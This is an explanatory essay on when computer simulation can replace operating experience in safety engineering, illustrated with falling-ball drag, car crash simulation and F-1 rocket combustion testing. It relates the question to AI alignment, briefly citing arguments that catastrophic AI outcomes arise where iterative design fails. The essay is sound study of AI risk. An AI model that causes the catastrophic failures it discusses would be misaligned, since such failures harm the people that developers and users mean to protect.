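# When simulation can speed up safety science, and whether AI alignment qualifies

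## What simulation does and the claim to be tested

A computer simulation uses a model of a system to calculate how the system will behave, without anyone having to build or break the real thing. Engineers use simulations to predict how a car body crumples, how hot reactor fuel gets after a pipe breaks, and how hard a river pushes on a bridge pier. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), a US study of how far such calculations can be trusted, describes them as physical rules, such as the conservation of mass, written as equations that a computer can solve. It adds that they all share the feature that "they are not reality."

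Engineers usually learn about safety slowly, by running what they build for years and studying what goes wrong. Simulation has sometimes let them learn in years what would have taken decades of operating experience, because they could simulate an accident many times without a real one happening. In other fields, it helped little or misled people. One explanation is that simulation worked where engineers knew the governing equations (the mathematical laws that determine how a system changes over time) and had checked them against experiments, and that it failed where nobody understood the dynamics well.

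Whether that explanation is right matters for AI alignment, the work of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody tested. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth observes that most technical fields can rely on trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it, and argues that the worlds in which AI kills us are mostly ones where this loop fails. A fast transition to advanced AI could be enough to break the loop, because developers cannot gain decades of operating experience in a few years. But if simulation, or AI systems that run the research themselves, can speed up the learning, developers could do much more safety work in those years, and a fast transition would be less dangerous than its length suggests.

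### A falling ball

Take a smooth 7 kg ball, 22 cm across, roughly a bowling ball, and drop it from a great height. Gravity pulls it down and air resistance pushes back, growing with the square of the speed. Newton's second law turns the two forces into a governing equation:

$$m\frac{dv}{dt} = mg - \tfrac{1}{2}\rho C_d A v^2$$

Here $m$ is the mass, $v$ the speed, $t$ the time, $g$ the acceleration of gravity (9.81 m/s²), $\rho$ the density of air (1.2 kg/m³) and $A$ the ball's cross-section (0.038 m²). The drag coefficient, $C_d$, is a pure number that measures how strongly air resists a particular shape. Its usual value for a smooth sphere at modest speeds is 0.47.

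The computer also needs starting conditions, in this case a ball at rest. It works out the acceleration, supposes that this stays constant for a short time step, updates the speed and begins again. With steps of one second the speed goes from 0 to 9.81 m/s, then to 19.47, then to 28.70. Each second adds a little less than the one before, and the speed levels off where drag equals weight. Setting the two forces equal gives this terminal speed directly:

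$$v_t = \sqrt{\frac{2mg}{\rho C_d A}} \approx 80 \text{ m/s}$$

Newton's law is general, and physicists had confirmed it on planets and pendulums long before it was applied to this ball. The drag coefficient is a fitted part, or "closure", which is a formula or number that engineers set from measurements because the laws do not supply it in usable form. A first-principles model is derived from established general laws without fitting the behaviour it is meant to predict, so it would have no fitted parts of this kind, whereas most engineering simulations have several.

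The figure of 0.47 comes from tests at speeds well below 80 m/s. How air flows around the ball depends on the Reynolds number, which is speed times diameter divided by the fluid's kinematic viscosity, a measure of its resistance to flow. At low Reynolds numbers, the thin layer of air next to the ball moves smoothly and separates early, leaving a broad wake that slows the ball. Above a critical value, the layer becomes turbulent and stays attached further round the back, so the wake narrows and the drag suddenly falls. Fluid dynamicists call this the drag crisis. *The Partially Saturated Cells Method for Complex Moving Geometries in Turbulent Flow* (2026) puts it near a Reynolds number of 300,000 for smooth spheres. The ball reaches that value at about 20 m/s, after falling about 22 metres in two seconds. At 80 m/s, its Reynolds number is nearly 1.2 million.

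With a drag coefficient of 0.2, a rough value for speeds past the drag crisis, the same formula gives a terminal speed of about 123 m/s. The ball lands about 50% faster than the first calculation predicted and carries 2.35 times the energy, so it would break through a roof designed to stop it at 80 m/s.

The drag coefficient of 0.2 is itself only approximate. *Drag coefficient for irregularly shaped grains* (2024) gives a smooth sphere's lowest coefficient, just past the drag crisis, as about 0.07. In *Polymer and surface roughness effects on the drag crisis for falling spheres*, Lyotard, Shew and colleagues (2007) dropped steel ball bearings down a two-metre tank of water, tracked them with ultrasound, and found a coefficient just past the crisis twice as high as wind tunnels give. Coefficients of 0.07 and 0.14 would mean terminal speeds of 207 and 147 m/s. Neither speed is a serious prediction,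 because drag rises again at higher Reynolds numbers and the ball would already be past the minimum. But the difference between them shows how much the calculated speed depends on the fitted drag coefficient.

The tank experiments also showed how much physics one number can hide. Newton's equation was equally true of all the balls, but they fell in different ways. A 60 mm ball that had seemed to be approaching a steady speed sped up again when it reached the drag crisis, at about 3.5 m/s. Grooves half a millimetre deep lowered the Reynolds number at which the crisis began from 280,000 to 80,000, and raised the terminal speed of a 40 mm ball from 2.5 to 3.4 m/s. A layer of glued-on glass beads reduced the drag less than the grooves did and produced no clear crisis, and Lyotard and colleagues could not explain the difference.

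In principle, a simulation could compute drag from the Navier–Stokes equations, which physicists have had since the nineteenth century, instead of relying on a measured value such as 0.47. But solving those equations through the drag crisis is so difficult that people may still prefer to measure. *The Partially Saturated Cells Method for Complex Moving Geometries in Turbulent Flow* uses a sphere crossing the drag crisis as a deliberately demanding test of a new numerical method. In *Resolution of d'Alembert's paradox using slip boundary conditions* (2022), simulated drag on cylinders came close to the measured values, but the crisis itself remains "not fully explained".

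### Verification, validation and the tested range

Verification means checking that the computer solves the chosen equations correctly. This is easy for the ball, because its equation has an exact solution, $v = v_t \tanh(gt/v_t)$. After five seconds the exact speed is 43.7 m/s. Computing it in one-second steps gives 44.9 m/s, and steps of a tenth of a second give 43.8 m/s. Both step sizes give the correct terminal speed, because the speed stops changing only where drag balances weight. The example illustrates why the National Research Council insists that verification means little until someone has named the quantity of interest, since the same numerical error can make one result wrong without affecting another.

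Verification checks only how accurately a simulation solves its equations, so it could not have caught the drag crisis. A programmer could shrink the time step until the speeds agreed with the exact solution to ten decimal places and still be wrong by 43 m/s. Catching the error takes validation, which means comparing the simulation's predictions with measurements of the real system. Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch draw the same distinction in a report from Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons and engineering laboratory. Verification and validation both measure the size of a discrepancy, and someone then has to decide whether it is small enough for the purpose.

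A validated simulation also has a tested range, the conditions under which somebody has compared it with measurements. Suppose an experimenter drops the ball from every height up to 20 metres and finds that the simulation with 0.47 matches every time. None of those drops reaches the crisis. They also hardly test the coefficient, because over 20 metres the air lowers the landing speed by only 0.3 m/s, from 19.8 to 19.5 m/s, while the terminal speed depends heavily on the coefficient. The National Research Council recommends comparing what the available measurements are sensitive to with what the wanted prediction is sensitive to. It also warns that validation directly shows a model's accuracy only under the conditions that the observations cover. Safety engineers often have to judge a model's error for rare events when the validation data contain none, and the council listed how to do this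 as an unsolved research problem.

One way out is an anchoring experiment, a physical test whose main purpose is to show whether and where a simulation can be trusted. The builders of a new bridge at Tacoma Narrows, in Washington State, had to know how hard the current would push on the caissons, the huge boxes that become the towers' foundations. According to the National Academies, their flow simulation agreed very well with measurements on scale models at HR Wallingford, a British hydraulics laboratory. The designers could then use the simulation to judge their safety margin, particularly for the west pier, which the National Academies account describes as "untested".

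An anchoring experiment would be cheap and easy to run for the ball, but not for a reactor accident. *Resolution of d'Alembert's paradox using slip boundary conditions* points out that a 20 cm cylinder reaches its drag crisis at about 90 km/h in air, so an experimenter could study it from the top of a car driving within the speed limit.

### The claim and its two forms

The strong form of the claim is that simulation can substitute for years of experience if and only if people know the governing equations. The weak form is that knowing the equations usually helps.

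The closest published statements come from arguments about AI safety. In an example from one forum exchange, an engineer must ensure that the world's largest bridge will stay up. An assistant who has studied the records of millions of existing bridges reports that a scaled-up standard design will probably hold. The engineer still wants a simulation, arguing that it leaves little doubt about the model, while extrapolating to a record size leaves a lot. This argument seems right about why laws are worth having, but it assumes that the simulation includes whatever might bring the bridge down. The designers of the first Tacoma Narrows bridge used equations that were correct for the loads they considered, but they treated wind as a steady sideways load. In November 1940, a wind of about 65 km/h set the deck twisting until it tore apart.

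A related dispute concerns formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a design meets its specification. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, urges extreme scepticism towards claims that such proofs will soon give strong guarantees against major AI threats. Sceptics add that an engineer's figure for whether a bridge will fail is an estimate, based more on past results than on modelling in advance. A defender of formal methods replied that most engineering disciplines use layers of models, each justified by the one below. Chip designers work with digital logic, which depends on the physical layout of the chip, which depends on electrodynamics and the physics of materials.

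The drag coefficient similarly rests on fluid dynamics, and the stack explains well how a crude upper layer can be safe to use, because someone who understands the layer below knows when to stop trusting it. The same defender also described what happens outside that safe region. In a Rowhammer attack, the attacker makes a program access certain memory cells repeatedly until bits in neighbouring cells flip, which the digital model doesn't allow for. Unlike the ball, which left its tested range by accident, an attacker deliberately searches for conditions where the model fails.

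The falling ball refutes the "sufficient" half of the strong form. Newton's law was known and correct, and the arithmetic was right, but the answer was a third too low. The "necessary" half also looks doubtful. A table of measured drag coefficients at every Reynolds number up to two million would predict the terminal speed well, without any theory of why the drag falls. Experiments alone can even support statistical guarantees, as long as future cases resemble the tested ones. Programs that learn to predict a system purely from records of its behaviour are a stronger challenge to the "necessary" half. A law does let us predict beyond the measurements. For example, we know that gravity still pulls on the ball with the same force at 123 m/s without weighing it at that speed.

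That leaves the weak form, which is probably true and not much use. "Usually helps" gives no guidance to someone who has to decide whether a year of simulation can replace ten years of operation. Three narrower questions do better:

1. Do people know the law? For the ball they do. For some systems they have only regularities from past data, which may or may not continue.
2. Can a computer solve it for the safety quantity, the measurable thing on which a safety judgement rests? Here that is the speed at impact. A pocket calculator will do once someone supplies the drag coefficient; without it, the computer has to follow the air through the drag crisis. The question also assumes that someone can name the quantity. Steven Byrnes, in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, notes that a bridge designer can, down to the permitted sway in a given wind, and that nobody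 can do the same for an AI that founds and runs a company.
3. Has anyone anchored the simulation near the conditions that matter? Drops from 20 metres do not anchor a prediction about 80 m/s, however many of them there are.

The answers apply to a particular quantity, not to a whole field or program. With a drag coefficient of 0.47, the ball simulation gives an excellent estimate of how long a 20-metre fall takes, but its estimate of how hard the ball lands after falling two kilometres is dangerous to rely on.

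## Name the safety quantity and its equations, as in car crash simulation

Crash engineers can name exactly what they want to predict, which nobody can yet do for AI. They put a dummy in the car, record how hard its head accelerates and how far its chest compresses, and compare the readings with published limits. For the head, US regulators use the Head Injury Criterion:

$$\text{HIC} = \max_{t_1,\,t_2}\left\{(t_2-t_1)\left[\frac{1}{t_2-t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_2} a\,dt\right]^{2.5}\right\}$$

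Here $a$ is the head's acceleration in multiples of gravity ($g$), and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the start and end, in seconds, of the stretch of the crash, at most 15 milliseconds long, that gives the highest score. The limit for a dummy the size of an average man is 700. A steady 80 g for 10 milliseconds scores 572 and passes, while 100 g for the same time scores 1,000 and fails. Because of the exponent, an acceleration that is 25% too high gives a score about 75% too high.

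### How a crash code works

A crash code does the falling-ball calculation for millions of points. The program divides the car into small elements, mostly flat patches of sheet metal, and assigns each element's mass to its corners. At every time step it adds the forces on each corner, divides by the mass to get an acceleration, and moves the corner accordingly. From the new positions, the program calculates how much each element has stretched, bent or sheared. A material law converts that deformation into stress, which determines the forces for the next step. Where two parts touch, the program adds forces that stop them from passing through each other.

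The time step must be shorter than sound takes to cross the smallest element, or the calculation becomes unstable and the errors grow without limit. Sound travels through steel at about 5,000 m/s, so an element 5 mm across allows

$$\Delta t < \frac{L}{c} = \frac{0.005 \text{ m}}{5000 \text{ m/s}} = 1 \text{ microsecond}$$

At one microsecond per step, simulating a crash that lasts 100 milliseconds takes 100,000 steps. Halving the size of the elements doubles the number of steps and quadruples the number of sheet-metal elements, so the simulation needs eight times as much computation. According to BMW Group's *Hybrid homologation of the future* (2026), a virtual crash test can take around 30 hours on roughly 300 processors. For a crash of this length and step size, that is about one second of computing per step.

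Engineers can use a longer time step by making the smallest elements artificially heavy, because sound moves more slowly through denser material. Quadrupling an element's density doubles its permitted step, but the simulated car then weighs more than the real one. The *Crash Protection Virtual Testing Protocol* (2025) from Euro NCAP, the organisation behind Europe's star ratings for car safety, allows less than 5% of added mass, or 2.5% if the driver and passenger have separate models.

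The protocol also limits "hourglass" energy. Elements simplified to save computing time can fold into a zigzag that the program calculates as no deformation, so programmers add artificial forces to resist the folding. Those forces absorb energy that real metal would not, and Euro NCAP requires the total absorbed this way to stay below 10% of the energy that goes into deforming the model. An engineer can check both limits without crashing a car because they concern verification, not validation.

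### What the laws settle and what engineers must measure

A 1,500 kg car travelling at 56 km/h carries about 182 kilojoules of kinetic energy. If it hits a rigid wall and its front crushes by 60 cm, the average force is about 300 kilonewtons and the average deceleration about 21 g. These figures follow from the conservation of energy and Newton's second law, whatever the car is made of. But an engineer can't work out from these laws alone how far the front will crush, because that depends on how the metal folds and whether the joints hold. If the front crushed by only 40 cm, the average deceleration would rise to about 31 g.

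For the metal, engineers use fitted parts. One common material law, the Johnson–Cook law, gives the stress $\sigma$ at which a metal keeps deforming permanently. Without its temperature term it reads

$$\sigma = (A + B\varepsilon^n)(1 + C\ln\dot\varepsilon^*)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the permanent strain so far and $\dot\varepsilon^*$ is the rate of straining relative to a reference rate. Laboratories find $A$, $B$, $n$ and $C$ by deforming samples at different speeds. The formula has this shape because it fits the measurements reasonably well, so it has the same standing as the ball's drag coefficient. Spot welds need fitting too. A car body has thousands of them, and the model needs a rule for when each one tears.

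Bohn and Lapré write in *Accelerated Learning by Experimentation* that finite-element models, which include crash codes, have "revolutionized experimentation" in several branches of engineering because they let engineers apply first principles to complex systems. For crash codes, this is only about half of the explanation, and an Austrian car developer learned how much the other half matters when it stopped building prototypes.

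### A side impact without prototypes

Magna Steyr, which develops and builds cars for other brands, used to build one or more generations of prototypes for each new model, crashing each generation to learn how to design the next. *A Novel Virtual Development Process for Side Impact at Magna Steyr*, by Eichberger, Michbronn and colleagues, describes a project in which the company cancelled the prototypes. Engineers had to order production tools based on a simulation, and changing the tools would be very expensive if the finished cars behaved differently.

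Instead of crashing whole cars, the engineers ran smaller tests, first on materials, then on parts, then on a sled. The new door trims did not exist yet, so they took trims from a similar car of the same brand, struck them with blocks representing a dummy's ribs, abdomen and pelvis, and simulated the same impacts. The simulations matched the tests poorly. The door lock had some play, which the model left out, and the metal door behind the trim bent. The team still judged the results plausible and continued. Next, a sled drove a door into a seated dummy. Two identical runs produced almost the same rib compression. The simulation predicted the maximum compression well enough, but the measured curves lagged behind the simulated ones, mainly because of a problem with the sensor that marked the moment of impact.

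Then the company crashed real pre-production cars. The cars met the requirements, but the side of the body moved inwards at speeds noticeably different from those in the simulation. Eichberger and colleagues traced the differences to the models of the honeycomb barrier that strikes the car, of high-strength steel and aluminium, and of the spot welds. High-strength steel was especially hard to model because stamping and heating it in the factory change how it behaves in a crash. The errors came from these fitted parts of the simulation, not from Newton's law.

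The sled tests could hardly have caught the error, because the engineers had set the sled's door to move as the door did in the full-car simulation. The tests showed what would happen to a dummy if the door came in at that speed, but not whether it would. They were therefore a useful anchoring experiment for the airbag and the trim, but not for the body structure. Eichberger and colleagues recommended adding an impact test on part of the body itself, which would require prototype sheet-metal parts.

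They call the procedure effective because the car met its requirements in the end. That seems a fair verdict on the project, but it is weaker evidence that the simulation was accurate, because a design with some safety margin can pass even when the prediction behind it is off.

### How much time simulation saved

Judging whether simulation sped up the industry takes more than one case. *Capturing the Real Value of Innovation Tools*, by Stefan Thomke of Harvard Business School in MIT Sloan Management Review, makes the broadest comparison cited here, drawing on 72 car projects in the United States, Europe and Japan between 1980 and 1999. Thomke and Takahiro Fujimoto of the University of Tokyo began the last round of data collection in 1998, asking about 400 questions on each project and visiting the companies. They measured engineering hours and the time from first concept to first sale, and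 adjusted both for the complexity of the car.

Better simulation was not enough to speed up development. By the late 1990s, Western companies' crash models had more elements than Japanese ones, but the Japanese lead in development performance, which had narrowed in the early 1990s, was widening again. Some Japanese companies ran their first crash simulations within months of starting on the vehicle's layout, months earlier than other companies. The early models were probably crude, but Thomke argues that they made engineers find problems and talk to one another while changes were still cheap. Western companies also relied more on simulation specialists, who tended to separate the design engineers from the details of the design.

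The number of physical prototypes per project did not fall significantly either. Thomke suggests that the savings may have come just after the sample ended, or that tighter regulation may have created a need for more tests. Another possible reason, from his interviews, is that engineers who had spent decades learning from physical cars distrusted the simulations and built extra prototypes to check them, so companies paid for both. He thinks the engineers were sometimes right but that much of this checking was wasteful in crash testing, though it looks less wasteful after the Magna Steyr project.

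This evidence is observational, and Japanese and Western companies differed in many ways besides their software. It counts against the idea that a more detailed model speeds up development by itself, but simulation may still have saved time.

Spethmann, Herstatt and Thomke interviewed 29 experts from all the major German carmakers and from US universities for *Crash simulation evolution and its impact on R&D in the automotive applications* (2009). They divided 35 years of crash simulation into five phases, each of which changed either productivity or the kinds of problem engineers could solve. If that is right, the gains came in jumps over decades, and a study done between jumps could easily miss them. But the experts had built their careers on crash simulation, so interviews with them are a weak way to measure how much time it saved.

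Most accounts of more recent years come from companies with something to sell. In *Predictive Crashworthiness Simulation in a Virtual Design Process without Hardware Testing*, SIMULIA reports that BMW's engineers now get their first feedback from physical tests only after the company has its series production tools. SIMULIA sells the crash code that BMW chose and gives no schedules or prototype counts, so its account is only a lead to follow up. BMW says that it ran around 90,000 crash simulations for the latest 7 Series. At 30 hours each, they would have taken about three centuries to run one after another, and no carmaker could crash that many prototypes. But the number of runs is weak evidence of how many months they saved, and many may have been small variations on the same design.

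A better sign of progress is that a regulator now trusts some of the results. In February 2026, BMW Group announced that Germany's motor transport authority had accepted simulations as equivalent to certain physical approval tests, after an audit by the inspection company TÜV SÜD. BMW had spent about twenty years checking its simulations against real crashes. Its head of virtual safety work says they used to be good only for comparisons and now give reliable absolute figures. Simulations of two versions of a car share most of their errors, so they can rank the versions correctly even when both figures are wrong. Showing that a car meets a legal limit requires an accurate figure.

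### How crash ratings use simulation

Euro NCAP's rules, in force since January 2026, show this trust in practice. The manufacturer must submit its predictions at least two weeks before the physical sled tests and may not change the vehicle model afterwards, though it doesn't have to show Euro NCAP the model. It then runs two sled tests that match two of the simulated crashes. If the results agree well enough, its predictions for crashes without a sled test count towards the car's rating.

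"Well enough" means meeting two requirements. For the most important sensors, a score for how closely the predicted and measured curves agree must exceed 0.5. Where a measured injury value is at least half its limit, the prediction must also differ from the measurement by no more than 30% of the limit. A simulation that predicted 66% of the limit would therefore meet the second requirement even if the sled test measured 95%. This standard is loose for judging whether a particular car is just inside a limit, but reasonable for catching a badly wrong model.

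If the predictions fail, the manufacturer must show that conditions in the laboratory differed from those in the simulation. It may then correct the dummy's starting position, the seat's initial deformation, the belt's position and the recorded deceleration of the sled, and run the two simulations again. It may not change the material laws or the airbag model. This rule stops manufacturers from adjusting fitted parts of the model after seeing the test results, which would make almost any model appear to predict well.

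Simulation can now affect a noticeable part of a car's safety score. In Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Side Impact* (2026), 10 of the 35 points are for far-side protection, which means protecting someone seated on the side away from the impact. Four of those 10 points are for "robustness", or how well the protection holds up when the crash varies.

### Faster design and faster discovery

Crash simulation speeds up design towards an existing safety standard, but it helps much less with working out what the standard should be. A simulation can calculate that a head will accelerate at 80 g, but finding out whether that would injure someone requires knowledge of the human body as well as mechanics.

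Researchers answered that question through decades of experiments. From around 1940, a group at Wayne State University in Detroit dropped the heads of cadavers onto hard surfaces and recorded which accelerations cracked the skull. Experiments on animals and on volunteers riding sleds extended the results to longer impacts. The exponent of 2.5 in the Head Injury Criterion comes from fitting a curve to those data, and US regulators adopted the criterion only in the early 1970s. For the chest, Charles Kroell and colleagues struck cadavers with a heavy impactor and counted the broken ribs. The safety quantity therefore also depends on values fitted to data, which took about thirty years to collect.

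The Head Injury Criterion also ignores rotation. It uses only the head's acceleration along a line, although the Oxford physicist A. H. S. Holbourn argued in 1943 that rotation does much of the damage to the brain. Crash codes can easily calculate rotation, but a carmaker that scored 90,000 simulations by this criterion alone would not learn whether its designs prevented injuries from rotation. Euro NCAP's far-side rules now require manufacturers to predict how fast the dummy's head rotates, and the prediction is checked in sled tests.

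An example from medicine in Bohn and Lapré suggests how discovery can go faster. HIV can take many years to cause AIDS, so trials of treatments used to be very slow. In the early 1990s new tests could measure the amount of virus in the blood, which researchers suspected would predict the course of the disease. John Mellors and colleagues tested this using stored blood taken from 1,600 patients ten years earlier, and looked up who had survived. Six-year survival was over 99% for patients with the lowest levels of virus and 30% for those with the highest. Later trials confirmed that treatments which lowered the virus also slowed the disease, so researchers could then judge a treatment in months. The study was quick only because someone had kept the blood and the ten years had already passed.

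Records of real accidents do a similar job for cars. *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* explains that these records continue to show risks to certain groups of occupants that the tests should address, and Euro NCAP revised its protocols for 2026 to promote more robust restraint systems. Simulation can help interpret the records, because an engineer can reconstruct an accident, calculate strains in the brain that no dummy could measure, and check which of them best matches the injuries. That might save years of argument over candidate measures, but choosing between them still requires good records of real injuries, which faster computers do not produce.

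The same constraint applies to simulated people. Carmakers can now replace the dummy with a human body model, a simulation with bones, organs and soft tissue. Euro NCAP's *Human Body Model Simulations in Frontal Impacts* (2026) has a separate qualification step for these models, and the 2025 edition required evaluation under the protocol for simulated dummies first. A human body model can show where a rib is likely to break in a crash that nobody has staged, but the rib's strength is another fitted part of the model, and researchers still have to measure it by breaking real ribs.

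## Check that the equations can be solved, as in rocket combustion

A carmaker can simulate a crash in about 30 hours. In the early 1960s, the laws of gas flow, heat and chemical reaction were already known, but nobody could use them to compute whether the F-1, the engine NASA wanted for its Saturn V moon rocket, would burn steadily or destroy itself. Engineers instead tested designs by setting off small bombs inside running engines until they found a stable one.

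### How a flame feeds a pressure wave

Combustion instability is an oscillation in which pressure waves and burning strengthen each other. A wave passing through the spray of fuel and oxygen changes how quickly the droplets break up, mix and burn. The extra burning releases heat, which raises the pressure, and if this happens while the pressure is already high, the wave grows. Lord Rayleigh worked out the condition in the nineteenth century. Over one cycle of length $T$, the burning adds energy to the wave when

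$$\int_0^T p'(t)\,q'(t)\,dt > 0$$

where $p'$ is the pressure's deviation from its average and $q'$ is the same for the rate of heat release. The wave grows if this gain exceeds what it loses through the nozzle and at the walls. As Culick, in *Combustion instabilities in liquid-fuelled propulsion systems*, points out, a small part of the released energy is enough, because rocket chambers release a great deal of energy and lose little of it from the waves. The oscillation heats the walls and shakes the structure, and in extreme cases the engine fails.

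The timing of the burning determines whether it drives the wave. The main oscillation in the F-1 ran at about 500 cycles a second, so each cycle lasted about 2 milliseconds. Heat released in step with the pressure drives such a wave as hard as possible, heat released half a millisecond later has no net effect, and heat released a full millisecond late damps it. If a droplet takes 5 milliseconds to burn, an engineer who gets that time wrong by 10%, or half a millisecond, can predict no net effect when the heat is driving the wave as hard as possible.

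The frequency is much easier to estimate. The most troublesome wave in the F-1 travelled round the chamber, and for a cylinder of diameter $D$ filled with gas in which sound travels at speed $c$, such a wave has the frequency

$$f = 0.586\,\frac{c}{D} \approx 0.586 \times \frac{1200 \text{ m/s}}{1.0 \text{ m}} \approx 700 \text{ Hz}$$

The engineers measured about 540 Hz with a plain injector, the metal plate that sprays propellant into the chamber. This is lower than simple acoustics predicts, probably because sound travels more slowly through the cooler gas and unburnt spray near the plate. Simple acoustics gives roughly the right frequency, but engineers can't use it to predict whether the wave will grow.

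### Why the known laws were not enough

The F-1's injector was a metre across and sprayed about 2.5 tonnes of kerosene and liquid oxygen a second into a chamber at 77 times atmospheric pressure. In laboratory tests of single pairs of fuel jets, the average droplet was about 0.15 to 0.5 mm across. The flames around the droplets are even thinner, and the gas carrying the droplets is turbulent.

Turbulence alone makes the calculation enormous. Large eddies break up into smaller ones until friction within the fluid smooths them out. The ratio between the largest and smallest eddies grows roughly as the Reynolds number to the power 3/4. At a Reynolds number of one million, the ratio is about 32,000, so a simulation that resolves the smallest eddies in three dimensions needs about 30 trillion cells. Because these cells fill a volume, halving their size multiplies the work by about sixteen, compared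 with eight for the sheet metal in a crash simulation.

Chemistry adds more unknowns to every cell. A detailed calculation tracks between ten and a few hundred chemical species, with about five times as many reactions, according to Guo, Mao and colleagues (2025) in *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy*. They estimate that simulating the flame behind a single injector element typically takes a trillion cells and millions of time steps.

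In the 1960s engineers could calculate only parts of the problem. One calculation for F-1 conditions predicted that a fifth of the kerosene would still be liquid 30 cm from the injector, while others predicted that all of it would evaporate within 25 cm. The first calculation didn't include how fast-moving gas shatters droplets, which was one of the things the engineers most needed to know.

### Two thousand tests in four years

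*Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* (Oefelein and Yang, 1993) gathers the programme's surviving test records into one database. Between January 1959 and May 1960, engineers ran 44 tests of full-scale injectors. In 20 of them the pressure began to oscillate by itself, with swings well over 100% of the average chamber pressure, and the face of the injector burned. After more failures, the programme began an all-out effort called Project First in October 1962. It lasted until September 1966 and included some 2,000 full-scale tests, roughly ten a week, out of about 3,200 in the F-1's entire development. The engineers tried 14 injection patterns and 15 arrangements of baffles, metal walls that stand up from the injector and obstruct sideways waves.

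Waiting for instabilities to start by themselves would have been slow. If an injector design went unstable in one firing out of 200, about one launch in 40 would have an instability, since each rocket had five engines. To be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than one firing in 200, engineers would have needed about 600 stable firings in a row, which would have taken Project First more than a year for one design.

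So the team provoked the instability by detonating a powder charge of 13.5 grains, less than a gram, in the chamber, typically within a second of the engine reaching full power. The blast caused a pressure disturbance about as large as the average chamber pressure, and instruments recorded how long the engine took to settle. It had to settle within 45 milliseconds, or about 22 cycles. Each firing now gave the engineers a recovery time, so they could compare two designs after a handful of tests.

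| Change to the injector | Average recovery time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wider fuel holes, giving slower fuel and larger droplets | From no recovery to 183 ms | Adopted |
| Fuel jets angled to meet further from the injector, with slower fuel | From 183 to 27 ms | Adopted |
| Oxygen jets beside the baffles tilted away from them | From about 60 to under 13 ms | Adopted |
| Wider gap between the outermost jets and the chamber wall | From 165 to 7 ms | Not adopted, because performance fell |
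| Sloping ring around the edge of the injector | Under 20 ms | Not adopted; performance fell |

Individual results varied widely around these averages. The 183 ms average covers recoveries from 10 to 530 ms, and the comparison of wall gaps used just eight firings. The gains also did not simply add up. An injector with all three adopted changes averaged 46 ms over seven tests, just outside the limit, and the team kept adjusting the design until it completed its stability demonstrations in November 1965.

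Theory helped the engineers choose what to try. Experiments at Princeton had shown that the spinning wave needs much of the propellant to burn close to the injector, so the team tried larger droplets, which burn later and further downstream. But only firings showed how large the effect was. Even after the firings, the engineers could only conjecture why no injector without baffles ever recovered from a bomb. They never fully eliminated a mild 500 Hz "buzz" or settled what caused it.

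The final design ran for 61,564 seconds, or about 17 hours, in 703 engine tests. The 65 engines on the 13 Saturn V rockets that flew burned for a total of about three hours. Testing gave the engineers several times more running experience than all the flights did, and most of that test experience came before the first launch.

Fast full-scale testing can replace simulation when people can safely provoke the failure. The F-1 engine was unusually well suited to this method. Its instability developed within milliseconds, the test stand contained the damage, and engineers could replace a burnt injector. The bomb was also probably harsher than any disturbance in normal running. But the method covers only failures that somebody thinks to provoke, under realistic conditions. In April 1968, the second Saturn V to fly shook lengthwise because the engines' thrust and the flexing of the rocket reinforced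 each other. Tests of an engine bolted to a stand could not have revealed this. Engineers could not melt down a series of full-size reactors to study how they recovered, and it is an open question whether anyone can safely provoke the AI failures that matter most.

### What combustion simulation can do now

Simulation now works for some small combustion chambers. In *Impact of Fuel Injection Temperature Dynamics on the Stability of Liquid Oxygen-Methane* (2025), simulations of a small combustor distinguished stable from unstable cases as the fuel temperature changed. In the unstable cases, strong waves appeared at 4.3 kHz and at about two and three times that frequency.

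Full-size engines are much harder to simulate. Gatza and Huang (2026) estimate in *Component-Based Reduced-Order Modeling Framework for Rocket Combustion Dynamics in Multi-Injector Configurations* that a coarse simulation of a small engine with dozens of injector elements takes more than ten million processor-hours. A fine simulation would take over a billion, and a full-size engine with hundreds of elements would take over ten billion. That is about a million times the processor time of BMW's crash simulation. A computer with a million processors would need nearly 14 months for one run, and Project First would have fired almost 600 engines in that time.

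Guo and colleagues are more optimistic. They ran a flame simulation with 618 billion cells on a Chinese supercomputer, about a thousand times larger than earlier work, and say this makes a practical simulation of an engine with over 100 injector elements possible for the first time. Much of the speed comes from neural networks that replace the usual calculations of chemistry and fluid properties, so more of the simulation is fitted. The record run simulated a standard test vortex, not an engine. They estimate that each flame needs a trillion cells, so dividing 618 billion among 100 elements would give each less than 1% of what it needs. Engineers can still learn from a coarser simulation that uses a formula for the eddies it can't resolve, but the predicted stability may then depend on that formula.

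Engineers can reduce the computation by dividing the engine into repeating parts, training a simplified model of each on short detailed simulations, and joining the models. Gatza and Huang did this for a flat, two-dimensional combustor with seven injector elements. Their model ran about 7.7 times faster than the full simulation and reproduced how the main waves became slower and stronger when some fuel injectors shut down. They compared it with the full simulation, not with a real engine, so the agreement does not show that either one predicts a real engine's behavior. If the same speedup held for a full-size engine, a simulation that needed ten billion processor-hours would still need 1.3 billion.

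Some instabilities are hard to explain even from good measurements. *Ensemble Floquet Decomposition of a Transverse Combustion Instability in a Swirl-Stabilized Flame* (Quinlan, 2026) analysed velocity, flame and pressure readings, taken 10,000 times a second, from a combustor that oscillated at 170 Hz. A standard method for picking out oscillations missed the instability, and Quinlan needed a modified version to identify it. Quinlan's explanation of the mechanism is still a proposal. Of hundreds of duct configurations, only this one was unstable, so a simulation used as a safety check would have to pick it out from all the others.

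### Aircraft in cruise and near stall

Aircraft designers have the same trouble with turbulence, but they can avoid most of it in cruise, when the air stays close to the wing. They calculate the average flow and represent the eddies with a turbulence model, which is fitted to data and works well under these conditions. When the wing meets the air at too steep an angle, the flow separates from its upper surface, much as it does behind the falling ball, and leaves large, unsteady eddies. The wing then stalls, or loses lift, and the usual turbulence models become unreliable.

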